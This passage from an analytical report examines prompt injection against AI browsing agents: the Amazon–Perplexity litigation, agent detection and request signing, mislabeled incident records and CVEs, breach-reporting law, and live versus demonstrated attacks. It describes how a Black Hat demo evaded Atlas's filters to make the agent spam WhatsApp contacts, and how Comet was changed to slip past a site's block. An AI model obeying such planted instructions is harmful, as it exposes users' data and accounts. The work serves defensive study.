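This uncertainty is a better reason for a company to explain how it got its figures than to publish none. OpenAI already makes quantitative claims when it writes that few attackers have adopted the technique, that most attacks fail and that its defenses reduce real-world risk. Outsiders can't check these claims without numbers.

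A useful report would cover a stated period and give the number of tasks that agents carried out for users. It would also give the number of those tasks in which the agent read a confirmed planted instruction, the number in which the model tried to follow it, and the number in which the agent completed the action. The company would exclude accounts it believed belonged to testers and say how many it excluded. It would also count promotional instructions separately from attempts at theft, because a single total would mostly reflect whichever is more common.

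To estimate what its monitors miss, a company could have people review a random sample of tasks, with the users' permission. If they reviewed 10,000 tasks and found no compliance, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That would rule out compliance in ordinary use at the success rates seen in tests. It would still allow as many as 3,000 cases in every 10 million tasks, so the company would need a much larger sample to show that compliance is very rare. Users who volunteer may also be more careful than others, or may leave out their most sensitive tasks.

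## What websites can tell about agents in their traffic

Websites see less than developers do, because only the agent's requests reach their servers, and a site may not know that an agent sent them. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025, and the case has produced an unusually detailed public account of how a large site tried to recognize a browsing agent and block it.

### Amazon's complaint about Comet

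Amazon and Perplexity first clashed over a simpler product. In late 2024, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer in the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, says that this violated the terms of Amazon Prime and that Perplexity agreed to stop.

Comet shops in the customer's own account instead. According to Kaba, Amazon first identified Comet's agent in its store shortly before early August 2025, although the browser presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes the block as aimed at Comet's "digital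 fingerprint", the technical details that together let a site recognize a particular browser. Kaba sent his letter on 31 October, and Amazon sued the following Tuesday, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

Amazon argues that a hidden agent puts its customers' data at risk. Kaba supports this by citing press coverage of researchers' attacks on Comet, including Brave's. He doesn't mention any Amazon customer who lost data or money through Comet, or say how many visits Comet made. The costs he describes in most detail are Amazon's own, for tracking the agent and developing ways to block it. The letter is therefore good evidence that Comet visited Amazon and that Amazon wanted it to stop, but it adds no evidence that criminals have hijacked Comet.

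Perplexity answered that the agent acts for its user. It called the lawsuit a "threat to user choice" and said that Amazon did not believe in people's right to have an assistant, according to Customer Experience Dive. It also suggested another motive, saying in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

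That motive is plausible. Sellers pay Amazon to show their products high in the search results, and an agent can skip those products. Kaba also complains that Comet may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add items to an existing delivery, and neither complaint has much to do with security. But Perplexity has a commercial interest too, since websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself.

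### The rulings so far

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts while the lawsuit continued. She relied on the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and on a similar California law. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". She considered it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

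The injunction never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026). Perplexity told the appeals court that "the only relevant access" to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In its main brief, Perplexity warned that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026).

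The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity against Amazon on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The court took "whoever" to mean a person and considered Comet's agent a tool. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon's servers, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an AI browser.

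Amazon argued that the user can't be the only one accessing the store, because the agent stops working without a connection between Perplexity and the user's computer. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an Educated Guesswork blog post on the technology behind the case, replies that this connection is a commercial choice. Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the user's computer, and Amazon would probably object just as much.

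The court limited its decision to Comet's design and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut part of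 the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision depended on which computer contacted Amazon, so it might not protect Perplexity if the assistant works differently on those devices. The case is still open, and the August ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims.

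### Why a site has trouble recognizing the agent

When a Comet user asks for a product on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of this process. Amazon receives requests from the user's browser, much as if the user had clicked, and does not see the screenshots or instructions.

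Sites normally recognize a visitor by three things, and none of them reliably reveals an agent of this kind:

- The internet address belongs to the customer's home or office connection, because the requests leave from the customer's computer.
- The cookies, small pieces of data that keep a visitor logged in, are the customer's own. An agent needs them to buy anything in the customer's name.
- The user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser states what it is, can be the same as an ordinary browser's.

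The third of these is the basis for Amazon's accusation that Comet disguises itself. Educated Guesswork points out that browsers have imitated each other for years because sites often break or withhold features when they don't recognize the name. Chrome's string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi and Brave, which are built on the same open-source code as Chrome and Comet, often use Chrome's string. A Chrome string is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to deceive. The update that got around Amazon's block within a day is stronger evidence, if Kaba describes it correctly, because by then Perplexity knew that Amazon wanted to keep the agent out.

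A truthful user-agent string wouldn't solve Amazon's problem either. Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT's extension run inside Chrome, so "Chrome" accurately describes the browser but leaves out the agent.

A site can still look for subtler signs, such as a fingerprint or the speed and rhythm of clicks. Amazon detected Comet in 2025, though Kaba doesn't explain how. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, whose users began seeing a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognized at least some visits in another way. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how many Muse visits Amazon missed, or how many human customers it blocked by mistake. People who fill out forms with a password manager or navigate with a screen reader may click in ways that look automated.

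One visit can include both a person and an agent. A customer might log in, let the agent compare kettles, and then take over to pay, all with the same cookies. A site that reports how much of its traffic comes from agents has to decide whether to count this visit as an agent's, a person's, or both.

### Agents that run on a company's servers

Some browsing agents, such as Google's remote version of auto browse, run in a browser on the developer's servers. Their requests come from a data center, while few human shoppers' requests do, and the developer can publish a list of its IP addresses for sites to check. These agents also start without the cookies on the user's computer.

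Ropes & Gray advises developers that Perplexity's legal defense might not succeed in court if an agent contacts a site directly from the developer's systems. The ruling in Perplexity's case therefore gives developers a reason to run agents on users' computers, where sites have more trouble recognizing them.

IP addresses can't always identify an agent, though, because companies change them and many customers of a cloud provider can share one. Scrapers, which copy websites in bulk, also send traffic through home internet connections to avoid address-based blocks. The user-agent string is even less reliable, since anyone can enter the name of a well-known agent.

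### How signed requests work

A cryptographic signature lets a site check which company's agent sent a request without relying on its address. HTTP Message Signatures is a general standard for signing web requests, and Web Bot Auth is a way of using it for bots and agents. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
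2. Before the agent sends a request, its software puts together a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting, the time and an expiry time.
3. The software uses the private key to compute a signature for that text. It sends the signature in the request's headers, along with a list of what the signature covers, an identifier for the key and the location of the directory.
4. The site gets the public key from the directory and rebuilds the same text from the request it received. The signature matches only if someone with the private key signed exactly that text.
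5. If the signature matches and hasn't expired, the site knows which operator's key signed the request, and decides whether to let the agent in.

The signature covers the site's name, so nobody can reuse it to impersonate the agent on another site. Its short expiry limits how long anyone could reuse it on the same site. A valid signature doesn't show that the operator is trustworthy, since a criminal can also buy a domain and publish a key.

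In 2025, OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT agent, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, started checking such signatures the same year. Signing is easiest for agents that run on a company's own servers because the private key never leaves the company. If a developer put the same private key in every copy of a browser, any user could extract it and use it to sign any request. The developer could instead give each copy its own key or sign requests on its servers, but both take more work.

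The larger obstacle is that signing is voluntary. A valid signature can show that a request came from a particular operator's agent, but a missing one shows very little, because people don't sign their requests either. Developers will want to sign if sites treat signed agents better than unknown ones, but they have good reason not to if sites use signatures mainly to block agents. Perplexity had already refused to give Amazon a much simpler form of identification, a distinctive user-agent string.

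### Fraud committed with browsing agents

Criminals can also use a browsing agent for card testing and account takeover. In card testing, they make small purchases with stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work. In account takeover, they get into someone else's account, often with a stolen password. A shop or its customer loses money in both cases, but neither involves indirect prompt injection.

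A shop can see a burst of failed payments or logins but, like Amazon, has trouble recognizing whether an agent caused it. An ordinary script can test cards too, probably more cheaply. To attribute the fraud to a browsing agent, the shop would need a signature, a fingerprint known to belong to that agent, or records from its developer. A user-agent string that names Comet or ChatGPT is not enough, because a criminal could have copied it to make the traffic look legitimate.

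Companies that sell bot detection are well placed to look for this kind of fraud because they see traffic to many sites. But they profit if shops fear it, and their customers may have more trouble with bots than other sites do. A figure from such a company is useful only if it comes with the number of sites and visits, the period, and the test for calling a visitor an agent. It should also separate confirmed fraud from suspicious behavior. A rise in agent visits may mean only that more people are letting agents shop for them.

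Even a confirmed payment dispute is not always evidence of a crime. If an agent orders the wrong kettle and its user tells the bank they never approved the purchase, the bank may record it as fraud even though no criminal was involved.

Amazon also uses "fraud" in a broader sense in its lawsuit against Perplexity. In the original complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of intending to defraud it by sending requests that looked as though they came from logged-in customers. That accusation is about how Comet presented itself to Amazon, so it would apply even if every customer got exactly what they ordered.

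### What a record of a visit leaves unexplained

Suppose Amazon's records show that Comet ordered twelve packs of batteries, but the customer says they wanted one. The customer may have typed the wrong number, the agent may have misread "pack of 12" on the page, or it may have followed an instruction planted in a product review. Amazon could receive an identical order in all three cases, and a valid signature from Perplexity would confirm only that Comet placed it.

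Amazon could at least search its product page for a planted instruction, including in the photos, where Educated Guesswork says one could be hidden. If Amazon found one, it would still need to know whether the instruction appeared in the agent's screenshots and whether the agent would have ordered twelve packs anyway. If it found none, the agent could still have read one earlier in the task, in an email or on another site.

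Educated Guesswork suggests that a browser's developer could also send the agent commands that don't come from the user's request. The site would receive the resulting requests from the user's own computer, with the user's cookies. The appeals court's conclusion that the user "accesses" Amazon settles a question about the hacking law but doesn't establish who or what caused a particular order.

Perplexity could look for the cause if it kept the customer's request and the screenshots, since its servers receive both.

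## How incidents are recorded, relayed and officially reported

Few people outside a developer see records that detailed. Researchers and policymakers learn what has happened to browsing agents mostly from incident databases, security advisories and news articles, whose writers usually work from someone else's account. Claims tend to become exaggerated as they are repeated. For example, a database can list a flaw as an incident even though nobody is known to have exploited it, and a headline can describe a page with a planted instruction as a hijacked agent.

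### Two entries about Atlas

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It collects news articles about harm involving AI, mainly to inform policy discussions. At least two of its entries are about ChatGPT Atlas.

The OECD's October 2025 entry, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks*, covers a flaw in Atlas's address bar, which accepted both web addresses and requests to the agent. NeuralTrust, a security company, wrote text that looked like a web address but wasn't a valid one, and Atlas treated it as a request from the user. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get a user to paste the text into the bar. The flaw is therefore closer to ShadowPrompt, where the software misidentified the sender, than to an instruction on a page the agent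 reads.

The monitor classifies the flaw as an incident. Its explanation, written by a language model, is that the harm "is realized as the vulnerability exists and can be exploited". The entry doesn't identify anyone who lost data or money, and its summary mentions phishing and data theft only as potential results.

The December entry is about OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The OECD labels this one a "hazard" because "no specific harm has been reported". The October entry has a different label but no victim either, so the labels don't reflect any known difference in what happened to Atlas users.

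The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. By these definitions, a flaw that attackers could exploit is a hazard until it leads to harm, the last of the four findings, so the October label is wrong on the evidence in the entry. A researcher's warning is enough for a hazard, even without a planted instruction.

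### How the monitor chooses a label

The October mistake is easier to understand from the process behind it, which is almost entirely automated:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event".
2. Two OpenAI models classify each AI-related event from a short summary. GPT-4o mini discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
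3. The models then classify each article in the same way, using its own text. The event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which the software selects by the rank of their outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

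About 1,000 AI-related events go through this process each day. The OECD says in one place that around 10 a day are classified as incidents or hazards, and in another that the average is 30. It does not verify the news articles and warns that they may contain errors.

In the October entry, the model labeled nine of the 13 articles as incidents, three as hazards and one as background. Voting like this corrects random mistakes well. If the model mislabeled each article independently with a probability of 30%, the majority of 13 labels would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But the same model read all 13 articles, which covered much the same subject, so an error about what counts as harm would affect many of the labels at once.

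That seems to be what happened. The explanation for The Register's article calls the harm "either occurring or highly plausible", and the one for a TechTalks article refers to "realized or imminent harm". Under the OECD's definitions, an event is a hazard if its harm is only plausible. The model correctly labeled an IT Security News article about the same flaw a hazard because the article described no actual harm.

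Some of the votes were about other subjects. One article in the October entry describes malicious instructions that stay in ChatGPT's memory, which appears to be a separate flaw that LayerX found. Another discusses what Atlas might mean for web search. The December entry includes three Italian articles about browsers with poor privacy.

In December, the model also labeled coverage of the resignation email from OpenAI's own test inconsistently, treating the email as real harm in a Gizmodo article but as a mock-up in a MediaPost article. The entry as a whole still got the right label, presumably because most of its articles were labeled as hazards.

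The number of entries is also a poor measure of how many separate things happened. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later ones are likely to become a separate event, so one flaw can appear several times if the press covers it again. Two flaws can also share an entry, as happened in October. A researcher could still use the monitor to find coverage of Atlas quickly, but would then need to read the articles, because an "incident" label doesn't mean that an attack harmed anyone.

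### How claims grow in retelling

People exaggerate too. AI News (2026) claimed in its headline about Google's scan of the web that public pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". A page hijacks an agent only if the agent reads the page and follows its instructions. Google scanned archived pages, which can't show whether any company's agent did either.

Google described the activity it found as having limited sophistication. It showed one example of attempted data theft and said the website's author was performing an experiment. The AI News article doesn't mention the limited sophistication, the experiment, the pranks or the helpful notes to AI systems. Its most vivid passage describes a recruiter's agent that reads a job candidate's website and emails the company's employee directory to a stranger. The passage begins with the word "Picture", which marks it as an illustration,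 but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for something Google found.

Google predicted that attacks would soon grow in scale and sophistication, and the headline in effect presents that prediction as if it had already come true. SecurityWeek's brief summary of the same research was more careful. It described Google as trying to find out how far attackers exploit these weaknesses, and listed pranks, search promotion and helpful guidance alongside "some malicious attacks".

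Unit 42 reported the $5,000 PayPal order in March 2026, and Sewani included it in a collection published for Forcepoint in April. Google also published a post in April, and a story that covers both April publications can leave the impression that Google found the order. Google's post has no category for payments.

Wrongly crediting Google makes the order seem more important than it is. Google searched an archive of billions of pages and runs its own browsing agent, so a reader might conclude that such orders are widespread or that Google had seen an agent pay. Sewani presented the order as one of ten examples and showed no payment.

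A bigger change occurs in advisory AGS-2026-0020, *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing* (2026), from AgentGuard, a security service for AI agents. AgentGuard rates the threat as critical and credits Unit 42 with observing it. Under "Observed outcomes", the advisory lists agents that sent the user's environment (settings that often include secret keys) to an attacker's address instead of summarizing an article, and agents that used tools the user hadn't requested.

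Unit 42 did not report these outcomes, since it documented no agent that obeyed a planted instruction. The advisory also poorly describes what the instructions requested. Unit 42's closest case to data theft is the copyright notice, which it interpreted as a request for company contacts. Its tagline, which refers to adversaries who "exploit LLMs for high-impact fraud", may have contributed to the confusion.

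AgentGuard automatically sends the advisory to its subscribers, whose software then runs a check. The check may well be useful, since it makes sense to block a planted instruction before any agent obeys it. But the advisory has no known victim, so counting advisories as evidence of data theft would overstate the number of known thefts.

### The CVE numbers for Atlas

A page on the NeuralTrust flaw from Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, looks more authoritative than any of these retellings. It lists two flaws in Atlas, CVE-2025-12345 and CVE-2025-12346, gives them severity scores of 8.8 and 9 out of 10, and marks both as "exploited in the wild". The first is the address-bar flaw. The second would let an attacker put lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory, and matches the flaw LayerX found.

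A CVE number is easy to check because each one belongs to a single public record. Neither of these belongs to Atlas:

| Number | Flaw according to Aviatrix | Flaw in the official record |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-12345 | Atlas obeys text that looks like a web address | A memory error in LLM-Claw, a different program |
| CVE-2025-12346 | A website plants instructions in ChatGPT's memory | Unsafe file uploads in MaxSite CMS, software for running websites |

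The record for LLM-Claw appears in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same description in *CVE-2025-12345* (2026). The other record is MITRE's *MaxSite CMS HTTP Header uploads-require-maxsite.php unrestricted upload* (2025).

The dates suggest how this could have happened, at least for the first number. An organization can reserve a CVE number before publishing the details. VulDB, a company that catalogs flaws, reserved both numbers on 27 October 2025, as news sites were covering the Atlas flaw. It published the MaxSite record the next day, but the LLM-Claw record (12345) only in March 2026. Aviatrix's page cites articles from late December 2025, so its author may have found nothing under 12345. The MaxSite record, however, had been public for almost two months by then.

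The digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 also look like a placeholder. A person or a language model might have written that number in a draft as an example, then used the next number up for a second example. This is a guess, since Aviatrix doesn't say where it got the numbers.

In the official records, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none" for both numbers. CISA was assessing LLM-Claw and MaxSite, so this doesn't show whether anyone exploited Atlas. The records do show that the numbers don't support Aviatrix's claim.

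Aviatrix's listed sources don't support it either. They are an article on NeuralTrust's finding, OpenAI's post about its attack model, a news story about OpenAI's warning, and an article on LayerX's finding. All four are about researchers' tests and OpenAI's defenses. The page also estimates five days of downtime and a loss of $500,000, without naming a victim or explaining the calculation. Much of the attack is described in the past tense, including how the attacker gained further privileges after the "successful injection". The page reads as if a person or a program had filled out a form meant for real break-ins with details of a demonstration.

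Errors like these matter because people compile such pages into larger datasets. A program that gathers CVE numbers and their exploitation status could add two exploited flaws in an AI browser to its count. Checking the official records would take a couple of minutes.

### What four public lists record

Discussions of AI security often mention four other public lists. They have different purposes, so if an attack is missing from one, what that means can depend on the list.

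| List | Who runs it | What an entry describes | Whether someone must have been attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | An event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did | No, near-harm is enough |
| CVE list | The CVE Program, through many companies and organizations that assign numbers | A flaw in a product | No |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities | CISA | A flaw with a CVE number that attackers have used | Yes, though the attack may have failed |
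| ATLAS | MITRE, a US nonprofit | A technique for attacking AI systems, or a case study | No |

The AI Incident Database is the closest of these to the OECD's monitor. People submit news articles and other reports, and editors group those about the same event under one incident. An incident can therefore rest on a news story that nobody has confirmed. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that sorts the reports on each incident by type of harm and rates the severity of each type. The tool also gives a confidence rating, which depends on whether the reports contain enough information to classify the incident, so a detailed but false report could get a high confidence rating.

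Whether Brave's attack on Comet belongs in that database depends on how broadly an editor reads "nearly". Brave took over its own test account, so the attack nearly harmed someone only in the sense that a criminal could have done the same thing. Anyone searching the database for "Comet" or "Atlas" would also have to separate attacks on the agents from the agents' ordinary mistakes, such as an unwanted purchase.

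The CVE list covers flaws in ordinary software and in AI, including browsing agents, and two of the BragJack flaws are on it. A CVE number means that someone has identified a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. According to the MaxSite record, for example, working attack code is public, but CISA's assessment of exploitation is "none".

CISA's catalog of exploited flaws is meant to help US government agencies decide what to repair first. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and a clear remedy such as an update. Public attack code alone isn't enough. An entry for a browsing agent would therefore be much stronger evidence of real attacks than anything in the other three lists.

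MITRE built ATLAS to give defenders common names for attacks on AI systems, and it includes indirect prompt injection as a technique. Its case studies cover both attacks by criminals and exercises by researchers, and MITRE marks which is which. LayerX's puzzle page would be an exercise. Counting the two kinds together would repeat the mistake of counting demonstrations as attacks.

Searching any of these lists for "browsing agent" will miss some relevant entries, because the people who write them may use a product's name, "AI assistant" or just "browser". Searching for a browser's name returns far too many entries, since many flaws in Chrome, for instance, have nothing to do with Gemini.

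### Why a prompt injection fits a CVE record poorly

A CVE record works best for a flaw that affects particular versions of a program and that an update can fix. ShadowPrompt was one, and once Anthropic had fixed its extension, users could check their version number to see whether they were safe from it.

Brave's attack on Comet is harder to describe in those terms because it depended on how a model responded to a stranger's comment. Such a model usually runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can change it without users installing anything. A record that lists vulnerable browser versions would not help a user whose browser version stayed the same while the model behind it changed.

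It is also unclear what should count as one flaw for a CVE number. If each successful attack wording counts separately, a researcher could generate thousands of flaws for a single product by rephrasing. If the flaw is the model's general tendency to follow instructions in content, one CVE number could cover every browsing agent on the market, and nobody could close it. Either way, the number of CVEs would be a poor measure of a product's safety.

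Repairs can also be partial. Suppose a planted instruction works in 30% of attempts, and retraining reduces this to 2%. That is a real improvement, but an attacker whose page attracts 1,000 agents would still succeed about 20 times. A record that can only list a version as vulnerable or not vulnerable can't show both the improvement and the remaining risk.

Despite these problems, prompt injections can still receive CVE numbers. In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email could make its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant leak a company's data. The attack relied partly on gaps that Microsoft could close in the software around the model. A CVE number suits those gaps better than it suits the model's tendency to follow instructions in the email.

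Large developers usually assign numbers for their own products, so a developer that doesn't consider an injection a flaw may never give it one. When LayerX reported its findings, one company issued a fix, another closed the report, and three more didn't respond. Other organizations can assign numbers too. VulDB published the MaxSite record even though MaxSite's developer had not responded to the report.

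All of this limits CISA's catalog, which can only include flaws that have a CVE number. Criminals could use a planted instruction to empty a hundred mailboxes, and CISA couldn't list the weakness unless someone had first described it as a numbered flaw with a remedy. An entry in the catalog is therefore good evidence of attacks, but the lack of one is weak evidence that attacks on a browsing agent's model aren't happening.

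### Who has to report a leaked customer file

Laws can require companies to report incidents they would rather keep private. Suppose an employee of a German wholesale company asks a browsing agent to compare delivery terms on several suppliers' websites. One site contains a planted instruction that leads the agent to open the company's customer database, where the employee is logged in, and email a stranger a file with the names, home addresses and order histories of 8,000 customers.

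Three laws that people often mention in this context would treat the leak very differently:

| Law | Who might report, and to whom | Deadline | Does this leak count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The company, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Almost certainly |
| GDPR | The company, to its customers | Without undue delay | If the risk to them is high |
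| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's developer, to a national authority | Usually 15 days | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general models | The model's developer, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Debatable |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes any unauthorized disclosure of personal data that results from a security failure, whether the cause was a burglar, a careless employee or an agent. The wholesale company decides why and how to use its customers' data, so it must report the breach. It can skip the report to the authority only if the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, which would be hard to argue when a stranger deliberately obtained 8,000 home addresses.

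The agent's developer might have a duty too. If it handles the data on the company's behalf under a business contract, it has to tell the company about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. The situation is less clear if the employee installed the agent privately and used a personal account, because the company may not know that the agent exists.

The 72 hours begin when the company becomes aware of the breach, which may never happen if nobody looks in the sent mail and no customer complains. The law requires companies to protect data with suitable security, so if a regulator later learned of the leak, it could fault the company for having no way to notice.

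The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The law treats a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. Comparing delivery terms is not such a use. If the same agent had leaked the file while ranking job applicants, its developer might have had to report the leak if the developer had offered the agent for that purpose. The EU is still phasing in its rules for high-risk systems.

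The Act also places a separate duty to report serious incidents on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could argue that the leaked file qualifies. Another could reply that the duty concerns the large-scale dangers of powerful models, and that a single company's customer file is a matter for the GDPR.

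Even if the first lawyer is right, the model's developer has to find out about the incident. A company that makes an AI browser may rent its model from another developer, which would then see a request to send an email, with no obvious sign that the user hadn't wanted it.

SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, sets a much higher threshold. Its "critical safety incidents" include events such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after the developer loses control of it. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count if this makes a catastrophe substantially more likely. A leaked customer file would not qualify. An older California law requires businesses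 to tell residents about certain data breaches, but it covers only particular kinds of data, such as social security numbers and account passwords, so a leak of just names, addresses and orders would not qualify there either.

### What the reports would leave out

If the GDPR works as intended, the German company tells its data protection authority what kind of data leaked, roughly how many people are affected, the likely consequences, and what it is doing about them. It has to describe the nature of the breach, but the law doesn't specifically require the address of the supplier's page, the planted text or the name of the agent. The company could truthfully write that an unauthorized email was sent from an employee's account, and it might not know more than that.

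Authorities don't normally publish individual notifications, so the case could go through the legal process correctly and never appear in the OECD's monitor or the AI Incident Database, which depend on public reports. If the same page had tricked agents at 30 companies in ten countries, the companies might file 30 notifications with many authorities. No authority would have to look for a common cause, and without the page's address, it would be unlikely to find one.

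The GDPR also covers only personal data. If the agent had sent the stranger a price list, or paid $45 for a pair of running shoes, the company would have no data breach to report under that law. It might tell its bank or the police, but it would have no general duty to tell a regulator. Banks, power companies and some other businesses must also report serious security incidents under other rules, though a small loss would probably fall below the reporting thresholds.

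A private user has even less reason to report anything. Someone whose agent forwards their own email to a stranger has no duty under the GDPR to notify an authority. The agent's developer might have that duty if it is responsible for the data, but only if it notices the breach. No such duty arises when an agent recommends the wrong apartment, because that is not a data breach.

The GDPR, the AI Act's rules on serious incidents and SB 53 also don't require anyone to report failed attacks. An agent may recognize the instruction on the supplier's page and ignore it, or the employee may refuse to approve the email. A developer that collected such cases would have the best available warning that the page was dangerous. It could pass the address to other developers, but these laws don't require it to.

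## How live attacks differ from research demonstrations

Incident databases and news articles often mix live attacks with demonstrations, but the two have little in common. Researchers usually build an attack around one browser and use it to reach private data. People who plant instructions on websites usually write a generic order for crawlers, search engines or screening systems to drop their current task. In March 2026, Unit 42 contrasted the severe attacks in research with the "more limited, opportunistic manipulation" found in practice.

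| | Research demonstrations | Planted instructions in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reach a private account, file or password | Spoil the output, keep AI systems away or promote something; rarely theft |
| System targeted | Usually a named browser or extension | Mostly crawlers, then search and screening systems |
| Tailoring | Relies on the product's features and the user's logins | Usually none |
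| Steps | Several, often on more than one site | Usually one |
| Concealment | Text the user is unlikely to notice in a page, email or invitation | Often headers or code that browsers never display |
| Wording | Mostly new for each test | 54 templates cover 95% of the instances in the academic scan |
| Findings established | Compliance; the researchers arrange the exposure and stage the harm | Planting only |

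One attack that Zenity presented at Black Hat in August 2026 shows how much tailoring a demonstration can involve. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden text on the sign-up page told the agent to open the user's WhatsApp account and send every contact an invitation to the same newsletter, so the attack could spread from one person to the next. To get past Atlas's safeguards, the researchers avoided English, which the filters handled best, and mixed their instructions with the user's real request. They also told the agent that the WhatsApp contacts were fake. Most of this work would be useless against a crawler because it has no WhatsApp account.

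Website owners rarely tailor their instructions even to one company's AI. Of the 7,887 header instances that Khodayari and colleagues found, 6,535 used a header called X-AI, which could be meant for any AI system. Only a few used headers named after ChatGPT or OpenAI. The researchers think most of the data-theft attempts and destructive commands were meant for customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records. They inferred the intended targets from the wording, so these classifications are rough.

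The way attacks become public probably exaggerates the contrast between live attacks and research demonstrations. Researchers publish their most serious successes rather than harmless ones, such as making a browser write a poem. The web scans would have missed most attacks as specific as Zenity's, though they should have caught careless copies of published attacks.

### Exceptions on both sides

Some live attacks are much more careful than the typical planted instruction. The scam ad for military glasses was written for one kind of system, an AI reviewer, and contained 24 attempts to sway it. Attackers on GitHub tailored their instructions even more closely, naming a project's own agent and tools.

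Criminals have also combined injection with ordinary phishing. The security company Barracuda described one such campaign in October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The email looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open. Hidden text could make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article does not report that any assistant followed the hidden text.

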